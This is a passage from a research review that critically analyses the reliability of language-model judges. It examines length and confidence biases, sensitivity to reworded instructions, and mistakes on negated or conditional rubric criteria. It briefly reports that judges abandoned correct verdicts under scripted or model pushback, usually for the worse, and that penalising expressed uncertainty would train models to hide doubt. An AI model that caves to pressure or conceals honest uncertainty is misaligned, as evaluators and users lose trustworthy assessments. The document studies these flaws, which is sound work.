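The 21-judge audit by Norman and colleagues, which includes models released up to April 2026, contrasts with these results. Early studies of LLM judges had reported a strong preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues computed the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's choice. The largest value among the 21 judges was about 0.010, which means that length accounts for roughly 0.01% of the variation in that judge's verdicts.

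The safety studies are consistent with this, because their large effects came from apologies and stories. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword responses at greater length, win rates changed by less than 2.5 points. In their first test, most judges even preferred the shorter version. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. Its correlation with length was 0.003, but an apology shifted its win rates by 13 points. A developer who tested GPT-4o only for length would have wrongly concluded that style doesn't affect it.

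The tasks also differ. Norman and colleagues asked which answer was better, and an apology is not a particular reason to prefer an answer. Newer models could also explain part of the difference, but not the small length effect, since GPT-4o and other models from 2024 show it too.

More important, the audit compared unedited answers from different models, so length varied together with content. A judge that favored length on some questions and penalized it on others would also show a correlation near zero. Even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if longer answers tend to be more complete. The judges in the audit agree with human votes on about 80% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, and simple predictors that use length and other surface features can reproduce two thirds of those votes. A correlation of 0.001 is surprising given these figures, and an experiment that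 lengthens the same answer would be a more convincing test.

Norman and colleagues warn against generalising. They used one set of instructions and switched off the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They also say they haven't shown that the length problem is solved. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 biases, including length and assertive wording, and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several of them.

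### Does "I am not certain" change only the style?

Changes in expressed uncertainty are the hardest edits to classify. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) treats confidence as surface framing, like tone, so by its definition a judge's average score should stay the same when an edit changes the confidence but not the facts or logic. Chen and colleagues took the opposite view and removed added hedges from their list of harmless edits. Both positions can be right because they concern different criteria. As with the refund reply, a hedge can change the correct verdict on certainty without changing the correct verdict on accuracy.

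Judges do not hold steady when they grade correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark of answers containing epistemic markers, which are phrases that signal how sure the writer is. All the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for these phrases, especially those expressing uncertainty. This is an error, because a correct answer is still correct after "I am not certain". It is also a problem for developers who want models to admit doubt, because a model trained on these verdicts would learn to hide it.

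The best evidence on newer judges comes from peer review, where the criterion is overall quality and the right answer is less obvious. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite each paper in a confident version and a hedged version without changing the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. A rating above 4.5 counts as acceptance.

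| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 358B | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

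All six judges gave higher ratings to confident wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average difference was only 0.4 points, slightly less than the typical variation between its repeated reviews of the same paper. But its average rating is close to the acceptance threshold, so even this small difference moved many papers across it. Gemma and Qwen changed few decisions only because they rated nearly every paper far above the threshold.

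A second pair of rewrites shows how much of this is noise. One imitated native academic English and the other non-native, both without grammatical errors, and no reviewer showed a significant preference between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version of 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%, so a split of 21.0% to 2.8% can't be chance. Gemini's split of 15.1% to 10.1% is not far from its 11.1% to 10.9% on the native and non-native versions. When the researchers told the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher almost seven times as often as the non-native one, so the comparison can detect a preference for native English where one exists.

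Hedges seem to cause most of the differences in scores. The original papers have 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so only the hedged versions are far from ordinary academic prose. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores that all three commercial models gave. Removing emphatic words, such as "clearly", had a smaller effect, significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

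Whether the reviewers were wrong depends on whether the rewrites kept the meaning, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues are more sure of that than their evidence allows. Their embedding-based similarity scores are close to the maximum, but such scores can miss small words, as BLEURT did with "not". AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, was 0.895 for the hedged versions and 0.965 for the confident ones. The hedged versions' score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the expressions of doubt and emphasis, which suggests that the hedges caused part of the mismatch.

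The paper's sample rewrites change the claims as well as the style. One original sentence describes a method for changing a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The hedged version has "while seeking to preserve", which no longer claims that the method succeeds. The preceding sentence in the original says that papers with different styles differ in content. The confident version says they "invariably" differ, which is the kind of overclaim that Chen and colleagues wanted judges to catch.

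It is therefore defensible to rate a paper lower for expressing doubt about sound results, but not to prefer confident writing in general, because some papers claim too much and would be better with more hedges. Nearly all the reviewers preferred the confident version of both accepted and rejected papers (the exception was Gemini, on rejected papers). Rejection is an imperfect sign that a paper claims too much, though, since a conference can reject a paper whose claims are well supported. A better experiment would first have experts decide how much certainty each paper's evidence warrants, and then check whether reviewers prefer the version that matches.

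A preference for confident prose could explain both this result and the weak detection of removed hedges. Judges in Chen and colleagues' study changed only 21% of their verdicts when a "may" was removed, while here hedges lowered papers' scores. A judge that favors confident prose would mark hedges down but would not be expected to lower its score when one is removed, so the 21% figure may not mean that judges ignore hedges. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and criteria, and one removed a single word while the other added hundreds.

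## Does rephrasing the judge's instructions change the verdict?

Results for paraphrased responses and hedged papers are hard to interpret because the edits may have made the text better or worse. Rewording the judge's instructions avoids this problem because the graded text stays the same.

The largest test of this kind is the current JudgeSense, which replaces the withdrawn first version. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 880 items from collections that people had already labelled, and gave them to 25 judges. The items cover four tasks:

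- Factuality (250 items): is this statement accurate, yes or no?
- Coherence (250 items): how well does this summary hold together, from 1 to 5?
- Relevance (250 items): which of two passages better answers a medical query?
- Preference (130 items): which of two chatbot responses is better?

Each task has five instructions meant to be equivalent, and each item comes with two of them. One coherence instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)." Another begins "How coherent is the following text? Score it 1-5". The second also explains the ends of the scale, and both tell the judge to reply with only a number. It is hard to imagine a summary that deserves different scores under these two instructions.

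### Separating wording from noise

To tell the effect of wording from random variation, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran every item four times, twice under each instruction. They then subtracted the judge's self-agreement from its agreement across the two wordings:

Δ = agreement across wordings − self-agreement

If Δ is zero, rewording the prompt changes the verdict as often as repeating it does. If Δ is −0.10, rewording changes the verdict on about ten more items in every hundred. On coherence, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, so its Δ is −0.206.

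A noisy judge can look stable on this measure. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its own coherence rating only 67.0% of the time and matched it across wordings 61.6% of the time, so its Δ is just −0.054, even though its ratings agreed across wordings less often than Haiku's. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded the 11 of 98 results with self-agreement below 0.90. This rule could bias the averages, because self-agreement is one of the two terms in the subtraction. Without it, the average for coherence changes from −0.181 to −0.158, and the other three averages change by at most 0.005.

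The same problem appeared when the team ran Haiku inside an agent harness, a program that lets a model carry out longer jobs. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty. Haiku's self-agreement on coherence fell to 0.684 and its agreement across wordings to 0.560, so Δ shrank to −0.124. A developer who looked only at Δ would think the harness had made the judge more stable.

### What rewording costs on each task

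| Task | Judges included | Average Δ | 95% interval for other items | 95% interval for other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | −0.191 to −0.167 | −0.248 to −0.114 |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | −0.067 to −0.049 | −0.085 to −0.029 |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | −0.066 to −0.040 | −0.074 to −0.016 |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | −0.046 to −0.030 | −0.058 to −0.010 |

The first interval shows how much the average might change if the same judges graded different items. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated it in a separate analysis, whose averages differ from those in the table by up to 0.007. The second interval, calculated here from their published standard errors, shows how much the average might change with judges from other vendors.

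The second interval is much wider because the 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they may react similarly to certain wordings. Seven similar results from Qwen models are therefore weaker evidence than seven similar results from unrelated models.

Grouping the judges by vendor changed two of the study's four main claims. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. When they treated the judges as independent, the loss exceeded 0.02 on all four tasks. When they grouped the judges by vendor, it did so only on coherence and factuality. Preference fell just short after a correction for running four tests, and relevance was not close.

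The losses on preference and relevance are still statistically different from zero, but a large enough study would always find some effect, because the expected Δ is below zero whenever two instructions shift a judge's probabilities even slightly. The 0.02 threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since the team chose it after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

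### Why ratings from 1 to 5 are the least stable

Most of the extra instability on coherence comes from the number of possible answers. When a judge is between a 3 and a 4, a small change in wording can change its rating, whereas the same change may not flip its answer to a yes/no question. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by merging the ratings into two groups, with 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low". The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the number of possible ratings explains about 59% of the loss. The remaining loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality, down from three times. Splitting the ratings at a different point would change the 59% figure.

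Most of the changes are also small. The median judge gave the same rating under both wordings on 76% of summaries, but its weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.82, so most disagreements were by one point. Such changes matter little if a developer averages thousands of ratings and they cancel out, but they matter more if a pipeline discards every summary rated below 4.

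Yes/no judges aren't necessarily more trustworthy, because a judge that goes from nearly certain to barely convinced still answers "yes". The small losses on relevance could mean that judges are consistent when they compare passages, or that a choice between A and B is too coarse to reveal their inconsistency. JudgeSense can't distinguish between these explanations.

Judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best judge matched the rounded average of three human ratings on 45% of summaries, while always answering "4" would match on 35%. The judges may have had no firm basis for choosing between adjacent scores.

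### Which judges are stable?

Judges differed widely on coherence, with losses ranging from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. The newer Gemini model did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost 0.298, but Llama 4 Scout lost 0.330, about as much as the older Llama. Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that size didn't predict stability within that family. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.180, only slightly less than the much cheaper Haiku, although the comparison isn't exact because Opus ran at its default randomness setting and the other judges ran at zero.

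Llama 4 Scout's result is surprising because the model had tied for the highest invariance in Chen and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks and verdict scales, but a developer who had tested Scout only on reworded texts would have had no warning that reworded instructions could change a third of its coherence ratings.

The selection of judges has gaps. It leans towards small and mid-sized models and includes none from OpenAI. All the prompts are in English.

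The paired instructions may not be equivalent. An automatic check confirmed that both instructions in each of the forty pairs offer the same answers, ask the question in the same direction and name the same quality, but no person or model independently judged whether they ask for the same judgement. Some preference instructions ask for the "better" response and one asks for the "stronger" one, and a judge could reasonably read those words a little differently. Differences in meaning are a less plausible explanation for coherence, where the instructions are nearly interchangeable and the losses are largest.

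### Smaller tests with other kinds of rewording

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared two responses to each of ten questions. Each judge made every comparison 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases, two for GPT-4o mini and three for GPT-4.1 mini.

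With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Besides replacing "impartial judge" with "fair and unbiased evaluator", the second prompt added step-by-step instructions, which may change how a judge compares responses. Yagubyan also deliberately chose responses of similar quality. When a judge is almost evenly split between two responses, its majority can change between two batches of 20 even under the same prompt. Yagubyan doesn't report how often that happened, so we can't tell how many of the five changes came from the wording.

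The kind of rewording may matter more than the number of words changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several versions of a prompt for labelling texts about investors. Replacing words with synonyms shifted the labels by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points, and a version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. The study used only one prompt, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Still, it suggests that developers who test a judge by swapping a few synonyms will miss much of its instability. JudgeSense can't confirm this because it used different items for each pair of instructions, so the effects of individual wordings can't be separated from the effects of the items.

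*Jagged Judges* (August 2026), a study by Meta researchers, avoided paraphrases because a small change of wording can alter the meaning of an instruction, especially when the judge has to apply a detailed policy. It instead used three changes that carry no information: repeating the same prompt, adding 64 random characters to the instructions, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded items on safety, toxicity, political content and whether an AI had written a text.

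Averaged over the three tests, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable and Grok-4.1 Reasoning the least. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in JudgeSense. The study used borderline cases, which makes changes more likely, but on a five-point scale it counted only moves of two or more points, so it ignored most of the kind of movement that JudgeSense found on coherence. The rates also include ordinary noise. The judges were much less stable in conversation than under these meaningless changes, and reversed their verdicts in 25% to 71% of cases under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% when another model argued back, usually for the worse.

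### Is the instability an artefact of strict answer matching?

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive language models are to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. Many benchmarks score answers by rigid rules, such as looking for an exact string or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. If one template leads a model to write "fifty years" and another "50 years", a rigid rule may accept only one, though both answers mean the same thing.

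The paper's most striking case is Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each answer against the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

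Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this experiment varied only the prompts of the models under test, not the judge's. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the judge with GPT-4o mini, but they kept the judge's instructions the same across the 12 templates. The judge's task was also easy, since it only checked whether an answer matched a reference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge that rates coherence without a reference.

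This part of the reply is convincing. Bellibatlu and colleagues are less convincing when they say that their strict reading of answers can't inflate their estimates. Hua and colleagues object to exactly this strictness, and JudgeSense counts an answer that its program can't read as a disagreement. If one wording produces more unreadable answers than the other, the judge will seem to have changed its verdict. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance, where 33% of answers were unreadable under one wording and 12% under the other. The 0.90 rule excluded that result, but other judges with up to 9% unreadable answers remained in the relevance average.

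Unreadable answers can't explain the main finding, though. On coherence, they made up at most 0.8% of any judge's answers, far too few to produce an average loss of 0.181. On factuality, most judges gave none. Strict matching could account for some of the loss on relevance, which was already the weakest of the four results.

The two studies also measure different things. Hua and colleagues mainly measure how much a model's average accuracy changes between templates, which, like agreement with human raters, can hide changes on single items. In their human check, three students marked answers to 300 questions under 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others.

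### Do people react to reworded instructions too?

Survey researchers have long known that people can answer two versions of a question differently even when both mean the same thing. If human graders are just as sensitive to wording, some of the instability in the judge's verdicts may come from the task and not from the judge.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested the same instruction changes on people and on five open models. The people rated how offensive comments were or labelled the emotion in a text. Ten people answered each item under each wording, and nobody saw more than one wording of the same task. For the models, they collected 100 answers per item and wording. They then measured how much the distribution of answers under each new wording differed from the distribution under the original, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which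 is zero when two distributions are identical.

The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), mostly because the human samples were smaller, and two groups of ten people will differ by chance. Changing a conjunction, for instance, had no statistically significant effect on people but still gave a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32. The standard deviation between wordings is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so people's answers depended much less on which change they saw.

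People did react when the researchers replaced the names of the emotions with near-synonyms. Their divergence rose to 0.44, and the models' was between 0.35 and 0.48. A near-synonym of an emotion can cover slightly different cases, so this isn't necessarily a fault in either group.

Reversing the order of the labels is a better test because it doesn't change their meaning. On offensiveness, this gave a divergence of 0.48 for the model Mixtral 8x7B and 0.32 for people, which is close to the human noise level. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and label order affect people less than models, though reversed labels still had a statistically significant effect on people's offensiveness ratings, as did misspelt labels on their choice of emotion. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower divergence than people for reversed labels, at 0.18, but its larger sample makes the two figures hard to compare directly.

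Because each person saw only one wording, the study also can't show how often the same person would change a verdict. Measuring a human equivalent of Δ would require people to grade the same items several times, sometimes with the same instructions and sometimes with different ones, with enough time in between to forget their earlier answers.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that ambiguous items contribute to the problem. It compared texts on which three human coders agreed with texts on which at least one chose a different label. Models generally changed their labels more often between prompts on the texts that had divided the coders, although the strength and even the direction of this pattern varied between models. Some flips may therefore indicate that an item has no clear correct verdict. Better instructions might make a judge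 more consistent on such items, but they wouldn't settle which verdict is right.

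## Do judges apply negated and conditional criteria correctly?

The tests of reworded instructions rephrased a question without changing its meaning or reversing it. But some rubric items forbid something, some apply only under a condition, and some describe a fault that a good response should not have. Each of these can make it harder to work out which label to give.

### How benchmarks word a fault

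Criteria that describe faults are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI-written medical summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 12,218 (30%) described content that an answer should avoid.

*LexRubric* includes a typical example. A courier leaves a package containing a flying disc at the wrong door. Qian mistakes it for his own, opens it, and later refuses to give it back. The exam question is whether he committed fraud, and the reference answer is no. One rubric item awards 7 points for rejecting the fraud claim. Another deducts 5 points if the answer "identifies Qian's refusal to return the flying disc as fraud". The two items test nearly the same legal point, but a correct answer should get "true" on the first and "false" on the second. A judge that rates whether the answer is good, instead of whether it meets each criterion,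 will return "true" for both.

This mistake can change a score substantially. *LexRubric* adds up the points of all items marked "true" and divides by the highest possible positive total. Its printed example has four positive items worth 24 points in all, and a negative item that deducts 5 points if the answer calls the refusal fraud. A perfect answer scores 24 out of 24 on these items, or 100%. If the judge wrongly marks the negative item "true", the same answer scores 19 out of 24, or 79%. If the judge makes the opposite error, an answer that does call the refusal fraud avoids the deduction.

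Some fault items also contain a negation. In a dispute over an alleged loan, *LexRubric* deducts 8 points if the answer accepts that there was a loan "without questioning that characterization or providing counterarguments". A careful answer questions the loan characterization, so the fault is absent, the correct label is "false", and the answer keeps its points.

People who write grading prompts seem to expect judges to get undesirable criteria wrong. *RubricHub* (2026), *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) all repeat HealthBench's instructions on these criteria almost word for word. Zhang, Li and colleagues turn the verdicts into training rewards, so an inverted label would reward the fault. They also tried ratings from 0 to 10 and told the judge to score each item as written, so a 10 on "Is overly verbose"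 means the response is as wordy as it could be.

It is less clear how often judges invert such items. *LexRubric*'s judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59, but these figures combine positive and negative items. Experiments that deliberately change a criterion's polarity provide better evidence.

### One rule in four wordings

Han and Kim wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in four forms. This is a shortened version of one of them:

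| Form | Item |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor recommends professional help at least once. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not end the conversation without having recommended professional help. |
| Conditional | If the client has not said that they already receive professional help, the counsellor recommends it at least once. |
| Exception | The counsellor recommends professional help at least once. This does not apply if the client already receives it. |

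The affirmative and negated forms are meant to be equivalent, as are the conditional and exception forms. Each item exists in English and Korean, for a total of 96.

Six low-cost models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, applied these items to 60 real support dialogues translated into Korean and to 144 short constructed cases. Within each criterion, the constructed cases keep the counsellor's words the same and change one sentence by the client. For example, the client might say they already have a therapist in one case and deny it in another.

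Nobody labelled the correct verdicts, but comparing a judge's answers can still expose errors. The affirmative and negated items are both met if the counsellor recommended professional help, and both violated if not. A judge that answers "met" to one and "violated" to the other is therefore wrong about one of them. The same reasoning applies to the conditional and exception forms.

The six judges gave different verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms in 12.1% of cases with English items and 14.1% with Korean items. For the conditional and exception forms, the rates were 11.0% and 14.9%. When two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, so a rate of 12.1% means at least 6% of the individual verdicts were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because a judge that misreads both forms in the same way gives matching verdicts.

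The next table gives each judge's flip rate on the constructed cases, with both pairs of forms combined. The last column, Fleiss' kappa, measures how well a judge's verdicts agreed with each other when Han and Kim sent the same request three times. It is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two ratings.

| Judge | Flips, English items | Flips, Korean items | Agreement on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
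| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.6% | 3.8% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.1% | 15.6% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 14.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.7% | 24.3% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 11.5% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.95 |

The English column averages about 7%, well below the 11% to 12% for all the material, so English items must have caused more flips on the real dialogues than on the constructed cases. This could be because the real dialogues are longer, or because the judges had to apply twelve items to them in a single request but judged the constructed cases one item at a time.

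Some flips are due to noise rather than the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted the changes that occur when the prompt stays the same, but Han and Kim did not. GPT-5.4 nano often contradicted itself on identical requests, so part of its 24.3% is probably noise. A flip caused by noise still contains an error, but rewriting the item wouldn't fix it.

The proof also depends on the two forms having exactly the same meaning. Claude wrote all the items, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. The automatic check compared the Korean items with the English ones, not the affirmative forms with the negated ones. In seven of the twelve negated items, the rule is that the counsellor does not "end the conversation without" doing something. If the client has the last word, a very literal judge could decide that the counsellor never ended the conversation and so can't have broken the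 rule. Other items concern how the counsellor gives advice. If there is no advice, "met" and "not applicable" are both defensible, but a judge that uses one label for the affirmative form and the other for the negated form counts as having flipped. The 12.1% may include differences that aren't clear mistakes.

### Correct evidence, inverted verdict

Claude Haiku 4.5 made a clear error on the criterion that the counsellor should close with a summary. The negated version of this item uses a double negative ("does not finish the final turn without summarizing"). In one constructed case, the counsellor's last turn contains a summary, and the model correctly answered "met" to both English items and to the affirmative Korean item. But it answered "violated" to the negated Korean item, giving as its reason that the counsellor had summarised the conversation in the final turn.

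Haiku's reason is true and is exactly what the rule requires, but Haiku applied the rule backwards, as if it prohibited a summary. On this criterion, Han and Kim found 25 combinations of judge and case in which the verdict flipped between the two Korean forms but not between the two English ones. In 23 of them, the negated Korean item got the opposite verdict from the other three versions.

Someone who checked only whether Haiku had described the conversation accurately would have found nothing wrong. The judges wrote their reasons before their verdicts, so a correct reason did not guarantee a correct verdict. (How a model handles negation internally is a separate question.)

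The problem was concentrated in a few criteria. For the negated Korean items, agreement (kappa) between judges from different companies was −0.05 on the closing summary and 0.11 on the recommendation of professional help, compared with 0.58 and 0.92 in English. Three other criteria had a kappa between 0.41 and 0.45 in Korean. On the remaining seven, the differences between languages were small and went in both directions. Each value comes from only 12 cases, so these results can suggest which criteria to examine but little more. Han and Kim advise writing Korean criteria affirmatively where possible.

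### When does a condition apply?

Han and Kim also measured how often two judges disagreed with each other. The odds of disagreement on negated, conditional and exception items were on average 5.6 times the odds on affirmative items. For example, if two judges disagreed on 5% of affirmative items, an odds ratio of 5.6 would mean they disagreed on about 23% of the other items. The ratio does not measure how often a single judge contradicts itself.

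Some of this extra disagreement is to be expected, because for a conditional item the judge must decide whether the condition holds as well as whether the counsellor complied. Negated items are a fairer comparison because they require the same decision as affirmative ones. On the constructed cases, kappa fell from 0.89 for affirmative items to 0.78 for negated items in English, and from 0.83 to 0.51 in Korean. Giving the judges one example that satisfied the item and one that violated it raised kappa for negated items to 0.85 in English and 0.56 in Korean, so the gap between the languages stayed about as large.

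Conditional criteria also require judges to decide how literally to read the client. In 36 of the constructed cases, the client only hints at the exception, for example by mentioning "my Thursday sessions" without saying that these are with a therapist. The intended reading is that the exception applies, but a judge who reads the client literally would still require the counsellor to recommend professional help, because the client has not said that they receive it. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal reading in about 90% of its verdicts, while the two Gemini models did so about half the time.

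Neither reading is clearly wrong. Claude wrote the cases, and no person confirmed its intended reading. But two developers who used the same rubric with different judges would in effect enforce different rules. A rubric could avoid this by stating whether a hint is enough.

### Reversing the criterion

Han and Kim checked whether the verdict stayed the same when a criterion's meaning did. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) instead reversed the meaning to see whether the verdict changed accordingly. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, as the judge and took their material from HealthBench.

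One experiment used 1,000 conversations with responses by two models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another small model, Mistral 7B, reversed the meaning of one criterion per conversation, and the researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The responses stayed the same, so the verdict should have changed every time.

In a second experiment, the criterion stayed the same and the response changed. Mistral wrote one response intended to satisfy the criterion and one intended to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs.

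| Outcome | Criterion reversed, Gemma's responses | Criterion reversed, Llama's responses | Response reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| Verdict changed in the wrong direction | not measured | not measured | 17.8% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% | 21.7% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% | 22.7% |

The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when the criterion was reversed, and nearly all the failures were cases where it answered "not met" to both versions. When it had answered "met" to the original criterion, it changed its verdict in at least 84% of cases for Gemma's responses and at least 69% for Llama's, according to the published counts. This pattern suggests that the judge was not simply overlooking the "not", since it would then have repeated "met" as readily as "not met".

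The way Mistral reversed the criteria may explain much of this. The strict opposite of "tells the user to go to the hospital" is "does not tell the user to go to the hospital", and every response meets exactly one of the two. But a model asked to reverse the criterion might write "tells the user to stay at home". A response that mentions neither the hospital nor staying at home fails both versions, so a judge that marks both "not met" is correct. This would happen often with responses that leave out most of what the rubric asks for. Bagaria and colleagues don't report how many reversals were strict opposites, so 83.2% can't be taken as the judge's error rate.

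The second experiment doesn't have this problem, because the criterion stays fixed and each response is supposed to have a known label. Here the judge accepted 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Its verdicts matched the intended label about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper's text says that the verdict stayed the same in 39.6% of pairs, but the counts in its own table add up to 44.4%.)

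The judge changed its verdict in 55.5% of the pairs, which would give it an R of about 0.56, because R counts changes in either direction. In almost a third of those changes, the judge accepted the bad response and rejected the good one.

Mistral may have caused some of the errors, since a 7-billion-parameter model can easily write a medical answer that doesn't follow its instructions. The researchers checked the pairs but give no error rate for them. Chance may have added more errors, because the paper lists a high randomness setting for all its model queries and doesn't measure how often the judge gives the same verdict when asked again. The experiment is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B judges these items poorly, but weak evidence about judges in general.

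### Predicting the verdict without the response

Bagaria and colleagues also asked whether the judge's verdict can be predicted from the criterion alone. They trained a classifier on the text of HealthBench's criteria and the judge's verdicts, without any conversations or responses, and tested it on criteria left out of the training data.

Plain accuracy is misleading here because most verdicts were "not met". The classifier matched 82.6% of the verdicts on Gemma's responses, but always answering with the more common label would match about 89%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on "met" and "not met", so a program that always returns the same label scores 50%. By this measure, the classifier scored between 80% and 88%, depending on which of four models had written the responses. It also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark outside medicine.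 The paper's tables give different values for some of the accuracies, but they all support the same conclusion.

Bagaria and colleagues take this as a sign that verdicts partly depend on how a criterion is phrased. However, a perfect judge's verdicts would also be predictable, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. A weak model will meet "recommends seeing a doctor" more often than "gives the correct starting dose". The researchers respond to this objection with the reversal experiments, but those have the weaknesses described above.

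The paper's analysis of individual words has a similar problem. Criteria that contain "fail" or "not" received more "not met" verdicts, which the paper describes as negative judgements. But when a criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", "not met" means the response did give accurate information. Many criteria that describe faults contain these words, and most responses don't commit most faults, so a judge that made no mistakes could produce the same pattern.

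A better test would be to train the same classifier on human verdicts and see whether those are harder to predict. HealthBench includes 60,896 grades by physicians, according to *Does the Citation Matter?*, but they cover only 34 criteria, too few to learn much about wording.

### Negated questions about images

The clearest evidence with human labels comes from judges that evaluate images. In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators follow prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". To find a reliable evaluator, they had three annotators label each of 600 generated images and compared the judgments of eight vision-language models with the majority label.

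Each judge answered separate questions about the objects and properties in the prompt. One version of the test asked whether the bench was wooden, and the other asked whether the bench in the same image was non-wooden. The right answers are always opposite, and for a correct image they are "no" and "yes" respectively. The table gives the judges' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

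| Judge | Affirmative questions | Negated questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.743 | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.697 | 0.541 | 0.156 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.695 | 0.526 | 0.169 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.690 | 0.502 | 0.188 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.597 | 0.418 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.528 | 0.443 | 0.085 |
| VQAScore | 0.499 | 0.486 | 0.013 |
| mPLUG | 0.160 | 0.101 | 0.059 |

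All eight judges agreed less with people when the question was negated. Only the questions about forbidden properties changed, so the loss on those questions could be larger than the average across all questions. Qwen3-VL lost half as much agreement with 32 billion parameters as with 8 billion, but a larger model barely helped in the other family. VQAScore lost almost nothing, though its agreement with people was mediocre even without negation.

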